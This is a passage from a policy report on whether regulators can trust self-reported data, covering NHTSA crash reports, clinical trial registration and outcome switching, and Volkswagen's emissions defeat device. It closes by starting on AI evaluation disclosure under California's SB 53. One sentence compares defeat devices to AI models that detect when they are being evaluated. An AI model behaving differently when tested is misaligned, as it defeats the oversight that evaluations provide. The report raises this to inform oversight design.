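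Some of the savings came from cutting duplication. Companies no longer have to file separate reports on the same crash unless they have different information. NHTSA also stopped requiring a monthly report from companies with no crashes, although those reports helped the agency distinguish a company with nothing to report from one that had failed to file.

The public evidence for dropping Level 2 tow-aways is weaker. Of the 510 mandatory reports in the Autopilot investigation, 148 involved cars that lost grip on slippery roads or drivers who appeared to have turned off the automatic steering without realizing it. Such cars often ran off the road, and some probably needed towing even though nobody was hurt and no air bag deployed. NHTSA has not said how many of the 148 crashes had to be reported only because a car was towed, so outsiders can't tell how many of these reports the new threshold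 would have removed.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), carmakers' main trade group, asked NHTSA to go further and stop requiring reports on Level 2 systems altogether, because the driver remains responsible for controlling the car. By its figures, roughly half of new 2025 model-year vehicles had a common form of Level 2 assistance. It argued that NHTSA could learn about defects from consumer complaints and the other reports manufacturers already file.

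The two Full Self-Driving investigations give some evidence for each side. Complaints supplied most of the incidents in the traffic-violation inquiry, which supports the Alliance's argument. But mandatory reports supplied seven of the nine crashes in the poor-visibility inquiry, and complaints supplied none. Without the order, NHTSA might have found the visibility problem much later. NHTSA kept the Level 2 requirement, saying the reports had informed "numerous" investigations.

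The Alliance also says NHTSA underestimates the work. The agency estimates that each report takes two hours to prepare and expects about 3,700 reports a year on Level 2 crashes. But companies must also check many crashes that turn out not to be reportable. Under a separate program, manufacturers reported an average of 18,000 injury, death and property damage claims a year to NHTSA from 2018 to 2022. Not all of those claims involved cars with driver assistance, but the figure supports the Alliance's point that the number of reports filed is a poor measure of the work required.

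Another of its proposals would shorten the 30-second window to five seconds, in line with European practice. The shorter window would still cover Pony.ai's crash, which happened within seconds of its software shutting down, but would miss a crash in which the driver took the wheel ten seconds before impact and never regained control. NHTSA could test the proposal by publishing how many reported crashes fall between the two limits and how many of those helped it find a defect. It has invited more research on the question.

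The Alliance argues that NHTSA should make rules covering most new cars through a formal process with public comment, rather than by issuing an order on its own. NHTSA now plans to turn the order into a regulation through that process. The current version runs until April 2028.

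## Did registering clinical trials in advance stop selective reporting?

Sponsors of clinical trials must enter each trial's design and planned outcome measures in a public database in advance. Registration is meant to stop a company from hiding a failed trial, or from presenting whichever result looked best as the one it had planned to measure. It has probably made negative results more visible, and it lets outsiders catch changes to a trial's planned outcomes. But researchers still make such changes without saying so, and sponsors often fail to post results when the law requires them to.

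### What the FDA knows and what doctors can read

A company seeking approval for a new drug must give the FDA the results of all its Phase II and Phase III trials, which test whether the drug works. It also submits its plans before the trials start, so it can't easily hide a trial from the agency or swap the main outcome, as Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) explain in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*. Much of this material stays confidential. The FDA publishes its reviewers' assessments of drugs it approves, but most doctors learn about trials from medical journals.

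ClinicalTrials.gov is a public database run by the National Library of Medicine, part of the NIH. It includes trials that may never be part of a drug application, such as a university's comparison of two treatments already on the market. The law doesn't require sponsors to post results for Phase I drug trials, early feasibility studies of devices, or observational studies. By July 2024 the database held more than 500,000 studies (Califf, Cutler and colleagues, 2025, *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*). A preliminary FDA analysis found that fewer than 15% of the registered studies begun between January 2017 and January 2023 appeared to fall under the legal reporting requirement.

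A failed trial can therefore sit in the FDA's files while the doctors who prescribe the drug have no idea that it took place.

### From a public list to a legal duty

Congress created the registry in a 1997 law, which covered trials of treatments for serious or life-threatening conditions. The site opened in 2000, mainly to help patients find trials they could join, and registrations were slow at first.

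Medical journals then did more than the law had. In 2004, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its members would publish a trial only if the researchers had registered it in advance. The policy took effect in 2005, and the registration rate rose 73% in five months, according to Turner and colleagues. Journals could enforce the policy because researchers need publications and editors can reject a paper without going to court.

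A second law, in 2007, made registration compulsory for many more trials and required sponsors to post results, generally within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome. People disagreed about which trials the law covered until the government settled the question with a detailed rule that took effect in January 2017. The first results under that rule came due a year later, according to DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* notes that in February 2020 a federal court held that the duty to post results also applied to trials from the decade between the law and the rule.

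### The antidepressant trials that only the FDA could see

In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with the matching journal articles. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those appeared in journals. It had judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of those, 22 never appeared in a journal, 11 appeared in a form that conveyed a positive result, and only three were reported as negative or questionable, according to *Reporting bias in medical research*, a review of such cases.

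The published articles on antidepressant trials suggested that 94% had succeeded, but the FDA's figure was 51%. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports that every fluoxetine (Prozac) trial had published results, while 60% of the sertraline (Zoloft) trials and 67% of the bupropion trials did not.

The 2022 follow-up repeated the comparison for four newer antidepressants, which the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. In the table, the effect size is the drug's average advantage over a placebo, relative to how much patients' scores vary. A negative trial counts as openly reported if its journal article matched the FDA's judgment that the trial had not succeeded. The follow-up counts 37 negative trials among the older ones, while the 2008 study counted 36, because it classifies one trial differently.

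| | 12 older antidepressants | 4 newer antidepressants |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 74 | 30 |
| Patients | 12,564 | 13,747 |
| Negative trials openly reported | 4 of 37 (11%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Effect size in FDA files | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Effect size in journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Exaggeration in journals | 32% | 21% |

Reporting clearly improved, although more than half of the newer negative trials were still not reported openly. The estimate of the remaining exaggeration depends on which doses are included. When Turner and colleagues counted only doses the FDA had unambiguously approved, the difference between the journals and the FDA's files disappeared.

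Their list of the 30 newer trials also gives some evidence about registration itself. All 22 trials listed with a registry number reached a journal in some form, while six of the eight listed without one were never published. Among the negative trials, researchers openly reported six of the eight with a registry number and one of the seven without.

This doesn't prove that registration caused the difference. Five of the six unpublished trials tested the same drug, vilazodone, so a single company's decision could explain most of the pattern. A registry number also doesn't show that the sponsor registered the trial before it began. Turner and colleagues caution that lawsuits and bad publicity about antidepressant research might have produced much of the improvement without any new rules.

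The two registered trials that were not openly reported both tested desvenlafaxine, and both failed according to the FDA. Registration did not prevent the published article from combining them and using a different statistical method for patients who dropped out, which produced a significant result. The article put that result in the abstract and did not report the individual failures until the fifth page of the results section. The pooled result was not significant under the original method.

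When the FDA approved the antidepressant vilazodone in 2011, it had seven trials, two positive and five negative. A doctor searching the journals would have found only the two positive ones, and so couldn't have weighed the failures when choosing between antidepressants. The approval may still have been right, since a negative trial doesn't prove that a drug is useless and the FDA asks for substantial evidence of benefit, not a majority of successful trials.

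The confidential reports therefore more clearly informed oversight than the public registry did, because the FDA read them and based approval decisions on them. The registry was mainly meant to inform everyone else.

### How picking an outcome afterward creates a false success

Even when a trial is published, researchers can mislead readers by outcome switching, which means reporting a different main outcome from the one they said in advance they would measure. The result they report instead may be due to chance.

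Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce a difference at least that large no more than 5% of the time. If a drug does nothing, a trial that measures one outcome therefore has a 5% chance of a false positive and a 95% chance of correctly finding no effect. With two unrelated outcomes, the chance that both correctly show no effect is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. With 14 unrelated outcomes, it is 0.95¹⁴, or about 49%, so the chance of at least one false positive is about 51%.

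Half of those false results would make the drug look harmful, and a company would not choose them as its headline, so the last column of the table counts only false results that favor the drug, each with a 2.5% chance.

| Outcomes measured | Chance of at least one false result | Chance of at least one that favors the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 23% | 12% |
| 10 | 40% | 22% |
| 14 | 51% | 30% |
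| 20 | 64% | 40% |

The trials in the COMPare project, described below, planned an average of 1.4 primary outcomes and 12.2 secondary ones, or about 14 in total. If a drug were worthless, a company free to choose which of 14 unrelated outcomes to report would have about a 30% chance of being able to announce a success, 12 times the chance if it had to stick to one.

The real risk is usually lower, because outcomes in the same trial tend to move together. A patient whose depression score improves after six weeks will probably have a better score after eight. If all 14 outcomes always agreed, measuring all of them would add no risk over measuring one. But researchers can also choose among time points, subgroups and statistical methods, which gives them more chances than the outcomes alone would.

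Registration deals with this by having researchers name the main outcome before anyone can know which one will look best. They may still report the other 13, but readers can see that those were not the main test and be suspicious if only one of them succeeds.

### Large heart trials before and after 2000

If researchers had been choosing which outcomes to report after seeing their results, a rule against it should make successful trials rarer. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two (8%) of the 25 published from 2000 on.

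All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had been registered before publication. Kaplan and Irvin also found that 12 of the 25 later trials had a significant positive result on some other heart-related measure. If the researchers had been free to present those as their main results, the share of apparent successes might have stayed close to the earlier level.

Other explanations fit less well. The later trials did not use tougher comparisons, since 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones used a placebo. Industry involvement, which might encourage positive findings, was very common in the later trials. Unpublished failures are also unlikely to explain the change, because researchers publish nearly all trials of this size.

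The type of outcome also changed, but this can't explain the drop. Many of the earlier trials measured things like blood pressure or artery width, which a drug can improve without preventing illness, while later trials more often counted deaths, heart attacks and other clinical events. In Kaplan and Irvin's lists, 7 of the 14 earlier trials that used death or another clinical event as the main outcome showed a benefit, compared with 1 of 21 later ones.

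Better medical care is harder to rule out. If patients in both groups already receive good treatment, a new drug can add less benefit. The NHLBI was also more closely involved in designing the later trials, and may have chosen questions whose answers were more uncertain. Large trials often find no benefit anyway. Among 120 very large trials in *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, 33 had a significant main result that favored the treatment.

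Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as registered if it was in the database before its results were published, but 18 of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before 2000, when the registry opened. Many of them were probably under way before they could be registered. Registering partway through can still stop researchers from changing the outcome once they have seen the results, but it isn't the advance commitment that supporters of registration describe.

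Kaplan and Irvin say their data can't establish cause. The drop is too large to dismiss as luck, and a decline in selective reporting is a plausible explanation for part of it. How much of the drop is due to registration remains unknown.

### COMPare checks the journals

Registration works only if someone compares the plan with the published paper. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) did this in *COMPare* for every trial published in five leading medical journals over six weeks in late 2015. They compared each paper with the trial's original protocol or, if they couldn't find one, with its registry entry. When they found an undeclared change, they sent the journal a correction letter.

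The team applied CONSORT, a widely used set of standards for reporting trials, which allows researchers to change an outcome if they say so and explain why. Even by that standard, 58 of the 67 trials needed a letter. Papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. For 13 trials, the paper omitted at least one planned primary outcome entirely. The papers also added 365 outcomes without disclosing that they were new, an average of 5.4 per trial.

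The journals published 23 of the 58 letters:

| Journal | Trials checked | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 20 | 16 |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 | 5, online |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 2 | 2, online |

CONSORT listed all five journals as endorsers, but the *New England Journal of Medicine* told the team that it did "not, and never have, required authors to comply with CONSORT." It also said it lacked the space to report every outcome, which seems inconsistent with the number of unplanned outcomes in the papers. *JAMA* thought inaccurate registry entries were more a matter for the people who run the registries. *The Lancet* took an average of 150 days to publish the letters it accepted, by which time many readers would have lost interest. The *BMJ* formally corrected one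 trial's outcome reporting.

The *Annals* editors made the most serious counterargument. They wrote that planned outcomes can turn out to be poor choices and that advance specification is "not an altar at which to worship." They also said that registry entries can be vague or out of date, so they relied on protocols instead. The first point is fair, but it justifies only changes that are declared. The second carries less weight because COMPare found no public pre-trial protocol for any of the five *Annals* trials, so readers could not check them.

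Twenty trial teams replied to the published letters, according to a companion paper by Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), also titled *COMPare*. One team said it had listed all its outcomes before "unblinding," the point at which researchers learn which patients received which treatment. That is a reasonable answer to a charge of selecting favorable outcomes, since researchers can't easily tell which outcomes favor a drug without knowing who received it. But this trial had conflicting sets of outcomes in two registries and a protocol, so readers couldn't be sure which plan to judge it against.

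COMPare shows that undeclared changes were common, but it didn't examine whether they made treatments look better. Some changes were trivial, such as reporting a measurement at an extra time point. A 2015 review that Goldacre and colleagues cite found that, across 27 earlier studies, the median share of trials with a discrepancy in a primary outcome was 31%. Eight of those studies also examined the direction of the changes and found that they favored significant results in about half the trials.

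Checking a single trial's report against its plan took the team between one and seven hours. The *New England Journal of Medicine* suggested that readers could make the comparison themselves, but few doctors have seven hours to check one article. A public plan, whether for a drug trial or an AI developer's evaluations, restrains its author only if someone has the time and authority to compare it with the final report.

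Results posted on ClinicalTrials.gov provide another check, but they also often conflict with the journal articles. *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (Talebi, Redberg and Ross, 2020) examined Phase III trials in high-impact journals from 2016 and 2017. In 74% of them, at least one result in the registry differed from the article.

### Rosiglitazone

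Posted trial results have changed the oversight of a drug at least once. The drug was rosiglitazone, a diabetes treatment that GlaxoSmithKline sold as Avandia. In 2004, New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued the company for allegedly concealing negative trials of a different drug, its antidepressant Paxil, in children and adolescents. To settle, the company agreed to post summaries of its trials on a public website, which is why the rosiglitazone results were online.

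Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski of the Cleveland Clinic combined those summaries with FDA documents and published articles. In their analysis of 42 trials, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in May 2007, patients on rosiglitazone had 43% higher odds of a heart attack than patients in the comparison groups. The estimate rested on only 158 heart attacks among about 28,000 patients, so the true increase could plausibly have been anywhere from 3% to 98%. Nissen and Wolski also had only summaries, so they couldn't check individual patients' records.

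The FDA already had similar evidence. In 2006, GlaxoSmithKline had given the agency its own pooled analysis, which suggested an increase of about 30% in heart problems caused by poor blood flow. The FDA was still reviewing that analysis when the article appeared. The agency issued a safety alert the same day and added a prominent warning about heart attacks to the drug's label that November. In 2008 it began asking companies to show that new diabetes drugs did not cause an unacceptable increase in heart risk. In 2010 it restricted rosiglitazone to patients who could not control their diabetes with other drugs, while European regulators suspended sales.

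Later evidence made the danger look smaller. Researchers at Duke University re-examined the records of a large trial that the company had sponsored and found no increase in heart attacks compared with standard diabetes drugs. The FDA lifted most of its restrictions in 2013 and ended the remaining safety program in 2015. But in 2020, Joshua Wallach and colleagues reported in the *BMJ* that individual patients' data showed 33% higher odds of a combined outcome that included heart attacks, heart failure and death. The clearest increase was in heart failure, a known risk of the drug. The estimated increase for heart attacks alone was 17%, but the data were also consistent with no increase.

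The case meets the test for informing oversight, although the FDA might have reached the same decisions more slowly using the company's confidential analysis. The published summaries let outsiders find a warning sign and made it difficult for the agency to delay. To establish how dangerous the drug was, however, researchers also needed patient-level records, which companies did not have to post.

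### A reporting duty without fines

Sponsors who ignore the 2007 law have faced little risk of punishment. DeVito and colleagues checked the 4,209 trials whose results were due under the 2017 rule by September 2019. Sponsors had posted results on time for 1,722 of them (40.9%). Including late submissions, they had posted results for 63.8%, leaving 1,523 trials with no results in the registry. The share reported on time had not improved since July 2018.

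According to FDA training slides, the daily fines of up to $10,000 apply only if a sponsor doesn't correct a violation within 30 days of a formal notice. DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement could have brought in more than $4 billion by September 2019, but they found no public record of the FDA enforcing any part of the rule. Their figure is hypothetical because the FDA had not sent the notices that the daily fines depend on.

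When asked about this in 2018, an FDA official said that the agency's goal was "voluntary compliance" and that it concentrated on higher-risk trials and repeat offenders. The agency's few formal notices all date from 2021 or later, according to *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026). The FDA still lists no fines.

Robert Califf, who led the FDA until January 2025, and FDA colleagues defended this approach. They pointed out that most registered studies are outside the agency's authority, and that it must gather evidence that a trial is covered before acting. Outsiders can't always tell whether a trial is covered, because some of that evidence is in confidential applications. Califf and his colleagues also called the agency's step-by-step notices "very effective" for the trials that received them. UAEM, a group that campaigns for access to medicines and criticizes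 the lack of fines, agrees that the notices usually worked.

The FDA sends few notices even though they work so well. Limited staff may be one reason, as Califf and colleagues suggest when they mention balancing resources. The agency may also have less to gain from the registry than doctors do, because it already has the results for a drug under review.

By the FDA's count, 29.6% of overdue trials had no results by 2026. That is somewhat lower than the 36% in the 2019 study, but the two figures come from different methods, so the difference may not reflect a real improvement. In March 2026 the FDA sent bulk messages to sponsors and researchers about more than 3,000 trials, some of them publicly funded, and described the messages as an extra chance to comply before it considered further action.

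The FDA does not appear to have published how many recipients of the March messages then posted their results, though it could easily do so because the registry records when each sponsor submits. In October it sent noncompliance letters to two drug companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). Some enforcement therefore continued after March, but two letters aren't enough to tell whether the messages worked.

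*Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that results from studies linked to drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 took more than a year on average to become public. Some of that delay was probably lawful, since sponsors can postpone posting while they seek approval. The study covers a period before the messages, so it provides only a baseline.

Europe has similar problems. Bruckner (2026) reports in *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting* that a study found half of Europe's medicine trials were violating a new transparency law, and that the agency has since taken steps to improve reporting. European sponsors can also be fined, but Prescrire reports in *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026) that they rarely are.

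Compliance seems to be better when the FDA ties a study to a particular drug. For nearly nine in ten drug approvals that came with requirements or commitments to do follow-up studies, companies completed the studies and published most of the results, according to RAPS's *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results*. In those cases, the FDA knows which studies to expect, and the company still has a product to protect.

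### Why results go missing

Makary, then the FDA commissioner, accused companies of suppressing unfavorable results. Lawyers who advise sponsors mostly blame disorganization. Wicks and Clissold accept that some companies may hide results on purpose, but say the usual causes are missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion over who is responsible. Sometimes the sponsor no longer exists. In *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*, two lawyers at Hogan Lovells told Al-Faruque (2026) that researchers may not know about the duty to report results, or may think of a journal article as the way to publish them. *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement*, a guide from the law firm Foley, adds that trial sites can be slow to send sponsors their final data.

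These lawyers have clients to defend, but some of the evidence supports them. Companies have the strongest commercial reason to hide a failure, yet in the 2019 data they were more likely to report on time than universities and other non-industry sponsors. Trials sponsored by the US government did worst, with 31.4% reported on time. The sponsor's size mattered even more. The odds that a trial had any results in the registry were 17 times higher for the sponsors with the most registered trials than for those with the fewest, as one would expect if reporting depends on having staff who know the rules. In France, too, companies reported more often than public sponsors. Within three years, registries had results for 69% of private-sector trials completed there in 2021, but only 21% of public-sector ones.

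Universities also publish many results that never reach the registry. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* examined 1,091 trials at seven institutions that finished between 2014 and 2017. Only 46% had results in the registry, but 69% had a journal article, and 81% had reported results somewhere within five years. Not all of these trials were legally required to post results. A journal article is better than no report, but its readers still depend on what the researchers chose to emphasize, which is the problem the registry was supposed to address.

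Once a trial was overdue, companies were more likely than other sponsors to leave its results unreported, which fits Makary's accusation better than the other findings do. A company might have hidden a failure, or it might have abandoned the drug, laid off the team or gone out of business.

Nobody can tell from an empty entry whether the trial failed, so the empty entries can't show which explanation is right. But the FDA has the results of many drug trials in its files. It could compare the results that sponsors posted with the ones they didn't, much as Turner did with antidepressants, and find out whether sponsors are less likely to post results from failed trials.

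## Can regulators rely on tests that the maker runs? The Volkswagen emissions case

Volkswagen sold almost 600,000 diesel cars in the United States that it had built to behave differently during the official emissions test. A carmaker that does this can run the test correctly, report the results accurately and still mislead the regulator. Volkswagen's certification filings contained no sign of the fraud, whereas a trial sponsor that switches outcomes usually leaves a registered plan that exposes the change. A small university study of exhaust on ordinary roads led regulators to the fraud.

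### How a car gets its certificate

A manufacturer can't sell a new car in the US without a certificate of conformity from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). It also needs approval from the California Air Resources Board (CARB) to sell the car in California. Each application covers a "test group" of cars with similar engines and emissions controls, and the manufacturer supplies the test results itself, as the EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018) explains.

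The standard tests take place on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that imitates the resistance of a road. The car follows a prescribed pattern of speeds while equipment collects its exhaust. The basic pattern, called the Federal Test Procedure, simulates city driving and lasts 1,874 seconds, or about half an hour. Four others cover highway driving, aggressive driving, hot days with the air conditioning on, and cold weather. Regulations set out each pattern in detail, so one laboratory can repeat another's test, and the manufacturer also knows exactly what the test will look like.

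The application must disclose and justify every "auxiliary emission control device," meaning any part of the design, including software, that senses conditions such as speed or temperature and adjusts the emissions controls in response. Many of these are legitimate, but one counts as a defeat device if it makes the controls less effective in normal driving and no exception applies. The exceptions cover devices that operate under conditions substantially included in the standard tests, protect the car from damage or an accident, or work only while the engine starts, as well as some devices on emergency vehicles. According to the EPA, a defeat device can result from poor design as well as deliberate cheating, which is one reason it wants every auxiliary device disclosed.

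The EPA retests some cars at its own laboratory, choosing some at random and others because they seem riskier. Manufacturers must also test customers' cars at around 10,000 and 50,000 miles. These checks can catch a company that invents its results or sells emissions controls that wear out too soon. But until 2015 the EPA used only the standard test cycles for its retests, so a car that could detect those cycles would pass the EPA's test just as it had passed the manufacturer's.

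### What Volkswagen built and what it left out

Volkswagen described how it cheated on US emissions tests in a statement of facts attached to its 2017 plea agreement with the US Department of Justice. In 2006, its engineers were designing a 2.0-liter diesel engine for the US, where stricter limits on nitrogen oxides (NOx), a group of harmful pollutants, were about to take effect. Supervisors realized that they could not meet the limits and still attract enough buyers. Employees working under them wrote software that recognized the standard test cycles. The software ran the car in a mode that met the limits during a test, then switched on the road to a mode that sharply reduced the emissions controls.

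Some engineers objected in the fall of 2006. At a meeting around November, a supervisor told them to go ahead and, in essence, not to get caught.

Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, designed a different defeat device for its 3.0-liter engines. Cars with these engines injected urea and water into the exhaust to reduce NOx, but they used less of it outside the test. The cars could therefore have a smaller urea tank, which left more trunk space, and go longer between services.

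Around 2012, parts began to fail in customers' 2.0-liter Volkswagens. Engineers suspected that the software was keeping some cars in test mode on the road, which put too much stress on the exhaust system. They changed the software to start every car in road mode and to recognize tests better. The new version checked the angle of the steering wheel, because drivers don't steer during tests on rollers. Volkswagen installed it in existing cars during maintenance and told regulators and customers that the update would improve the vehicles.

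In certification meetings, Volkswagen employees described the diesel technology to the EPA and CARB in detail but left out the defeat device software. The company's applications to the EPA included a signed statement that, to the best of its information and belief, the emissions controls would not contribute to an unreasonable risk to public health. Supervisors knew the company would not receive the certificates if it disclosed the defeat device.

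If the rules had required only test results, Volkswagen could have submitted accurate figures and claimed that it had complied. But the rules also required Volkswagen to disclose the software, so leaving it out made the company's description of the car false.

### Three diesels on California roads

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, commissioned West Virginia University to test three diesel cars in everyday driving. The university proposed a budget of about $194,000 with several options and received about $69,000, according to its 2019 slides. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes fitting the cars with portable equipment that measured their exhaust on five routes, including a Los Angeles highway, the centers of three cities and a mountain road. One car also made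 a trip of nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State.

All three models had certificates, and none of the cars showed a fault code. CARB also tested two of the cars in its laboratory using the Federal Test Procedure. The table gives NOx emissions relative to the legal limit.

| Car | CARB laboratory | Five road routes |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen with a NOx trap | About half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
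| Volkswagen with urea injection | Just over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| Another manufacturer's car, with urea injection | Not tested | At or below the limit, except on the mountain road, where it emitted about 10 times the limit |

The study called the cars A, B and C. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later confirmed that the two with the highest emissions were Volkswagens. The road tests were easier than the laboratory test in one respect, because the engines were already warm and NOx emissions are usually higher after a cold start.

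These results did not prove that Volkswagen was cheating. The second Volkswagen averaged six times the limit on the long trip, but met it on some flat stretches at a steady highway speed. Thompson and colleagues also found that the first car emitted more NOx while burning soot out of its filter, and they suspected that this interfered with the NOx trap. They warned against generalizing from three cars. Still, the company now had a large discrepancy to explain to regulators, and the third car made it harder to argue that no diesel could meet the limit in ordinary traffic.

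### Eighteen months of explanations

Volkswagen employees learned of the results around March 2014 and formed a task force to answer regulators' questions. Supervisors decided to hide the defeat device while appearing to cooperate. In April, task force members briefed one of these supervisors on the fines the company could face for each car if regulators found the device.

CARB worked with the EPA, asked increasingly specific questions and tested cars itself. On October 1, Volkswagen employees told CARB that driving patterns and technical problems were among the reasons for the high emissions on the road. The company kept offering hardware and software "fixes" into 2015 without revealing the cause.

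In January 2015, CARB told Volkswagen that it would not certify the 2016 model-year cars with 3.0-liter engines until Audi confirmed that they didn't have the same problem. On March 24, Audi employees falsely told CARB that the cars did not have it, and CARB relied on that statement to approve them the next day.

Regulators also threatened not to certify Volkswagen's 2016 models, and the company's supervisors asked for a briefing, which took place on July 27. On August 5, two employees met a CARB official and again did not mention the defeat device. On August 18, supervisors approved a script for continuing the concealment at a meeting the next day. They hoped to get the 2016 cars with 2.0-liter engines certified.

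At that meeting, an employee disobeyed instructions and told CARB that some cars treated their emissions differently on the rollers than on the road. On September 3, a supervisor admitted to CARB and the EPA that Volkswagen had installed a defeat device, but falsely implied that he had not known about it before. The agencies made the case public on September 18 and put emissions at up to 40 times the standard, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. That figure is slightly above the highest multiple in the university's summary.

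The threat to withhold certification probably helped, because Volkswagen could not sell next year's cars without answering the regulators. But Volkswagen supervisors responded by planning another deception. Nobody can tell whether the employee would have spoken up without the pressure, or how long the company would have kept up the deception if the employee had gone along with the plan.

Even after this admission, Volkswagen did not disclose the defeat devices in its larger, 3.0-liter cars. Regulators found evidence of them through further testing, as the California Air Resources Board's *Air Resources Board notifies Volkswagen about additional diesel engine violations* reports. When the EPA issued its notice on November 2, Volkswagen denied having installed software to alter emissions "in a forbidden manner." On November 19, Audi representatives admitted that the cars had three undisclosed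 control devices. When the EPA questioned them, they admitted that one was a defeat device.

### The penalties and the value of the filings

EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* counts about 590,000 cars, from model years 2009 to 2016. Volkswagen agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil settlements, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. Earlier settlements of $14.7 billion and $1 billion dealt with the cars already on the road and the environmental harm, bringing the total to about $20 billion. A grand jury also indicted six executives and employees.

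The company pleaded guilty to three felonies: conspiracy to defraud the government and customers and to violate the Clean Air Act, obstruction of justice, and importing goods using false statements. The obstruction charge was for employees' destruction of documents as the company prepared to confess. Volkswagen also had to accept an outside monitor and test its cars with the same type of portable equipment the university had used.

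Volkswagen's certification filings did not inform oversight in this case, because nothing in them alerted officials to the defeat device. The EPA's notice of violation resulted from the road study, the regulators' questions and tests, and the company's eventual confession.

The filings did help prosecutors. EPA's *Laws and Regulations related to Volkswagen Violations* shows that federal law bans defeat devices, so installing one would have been illegal even without a duty to disclose it. But because Volkswagen had to describe its emissions controls to obtain a certificate, prosecutors could also show that it had deceived the government. The customs charge also relied on the company's own statements, because it had labeled each imported engine to say that the car met the emissions rules.

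The prospect of penalties did not prevent the fraud. Outside experts told the EPA Office of Inspector General that they had expected strong US enforcement and the risk of reputational damage to deter cheating. Volkswagen had already faced an enforcement case in 1974 for failing to disclose two devices on about 25,000 cars.

### Was Volkswagen an exception?

One company's fraud does not show that other manufacturers' test results are unreliable, and the EPA's explanation for missing it makes the case look unusual. The agency said that diesels were too small a share of cars to merit extraordinary oversight, that Volkswagen had hidden the software, and that the agency's standard tests could not detect such a sophisticated device. The outside experts agreed there had been no clear red flag.

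The EPA had been dealing with defeat devices since the 1970s. Its earlier cases involved Chrysler, General Motors, Toyota, Ford and Honda, and a 1995 case against General Motors covered 470,000 cars. In 1998, after the Ford and Honda cases, the EPA told manufacturers to disclose and justify every auxiliary device. It also expanded from one standard test to five over time. These changes would have given the EPA better information from honest manufacturers, but a dishonest one could still leave a device out of its application and program its cars to recognize the new tests.

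In September 2015, the EPA warned manufacturers that it might test any car under any conditions drivers could reasonably be expected to encounter. Its "special testing" included variations on the standard test cycles, new cycles and on-road measurements. In January 2017, the agency accused Fiat Chrysler of using an illegal defeat device in diesel Jeep Grand Cherokees and Ram 1500 trucks from model years 2014 to 2016. The Inspector General concluded in 2018 that special testing had been effective at finding problems at other manufacturers.

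A car can also pollute more on the road than in the laboratory without any cheating, because no fixed test covers every kind of driving. The third car in the West Virginia study met the limit on most routes but emitted about ten times as much on the mountain road. That result alone doesn't show whether the car had a defeat device. Before Volkswagen confessed, a European Commission working group was already adding road tests to the approval process to address the gap between laboratory and road emissions. Members of the group supplied most of the European data for ICCT (2014), a study of 15 recent diesel cars on 97 trips.

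This evidence doesn't show how common cheating was, and the on-road data come mainly from diesels, so they are limited evidence about the gasoline cars that most Americans drove. The third car's results suggest that a certificate could be a reasonable guide to performance in many conditions. But if regulators only repeat the manufacturer's test, they can't distinguish a clean car from one that detects the test. The same problem arises with AI models that can detect when they are being evaluated.

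Regulators can still leave most of the testing to manufacturers if they run some tests that the manufacturers can't predict. The university found the discrepancy with three cars and about $69,000. CARB and the EPA then took about 18 months to get a confession, which required their own laboratories and the power to refuse a certificate.

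## What AI developers must tell governments about their evaluations

AI developers don't need a certificate before they release a model. California's SB 53 requires them to post a summary of their evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do and how it behaves) on their own websites. California also receives some information in confidence, and European regulators receive a separate report. U.S. federal officials test a new model before release only if the developer agrees.

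### What California requires

California's SB 53 gives large developers three routine duties. They must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a transparency report when they release a model, and send California summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

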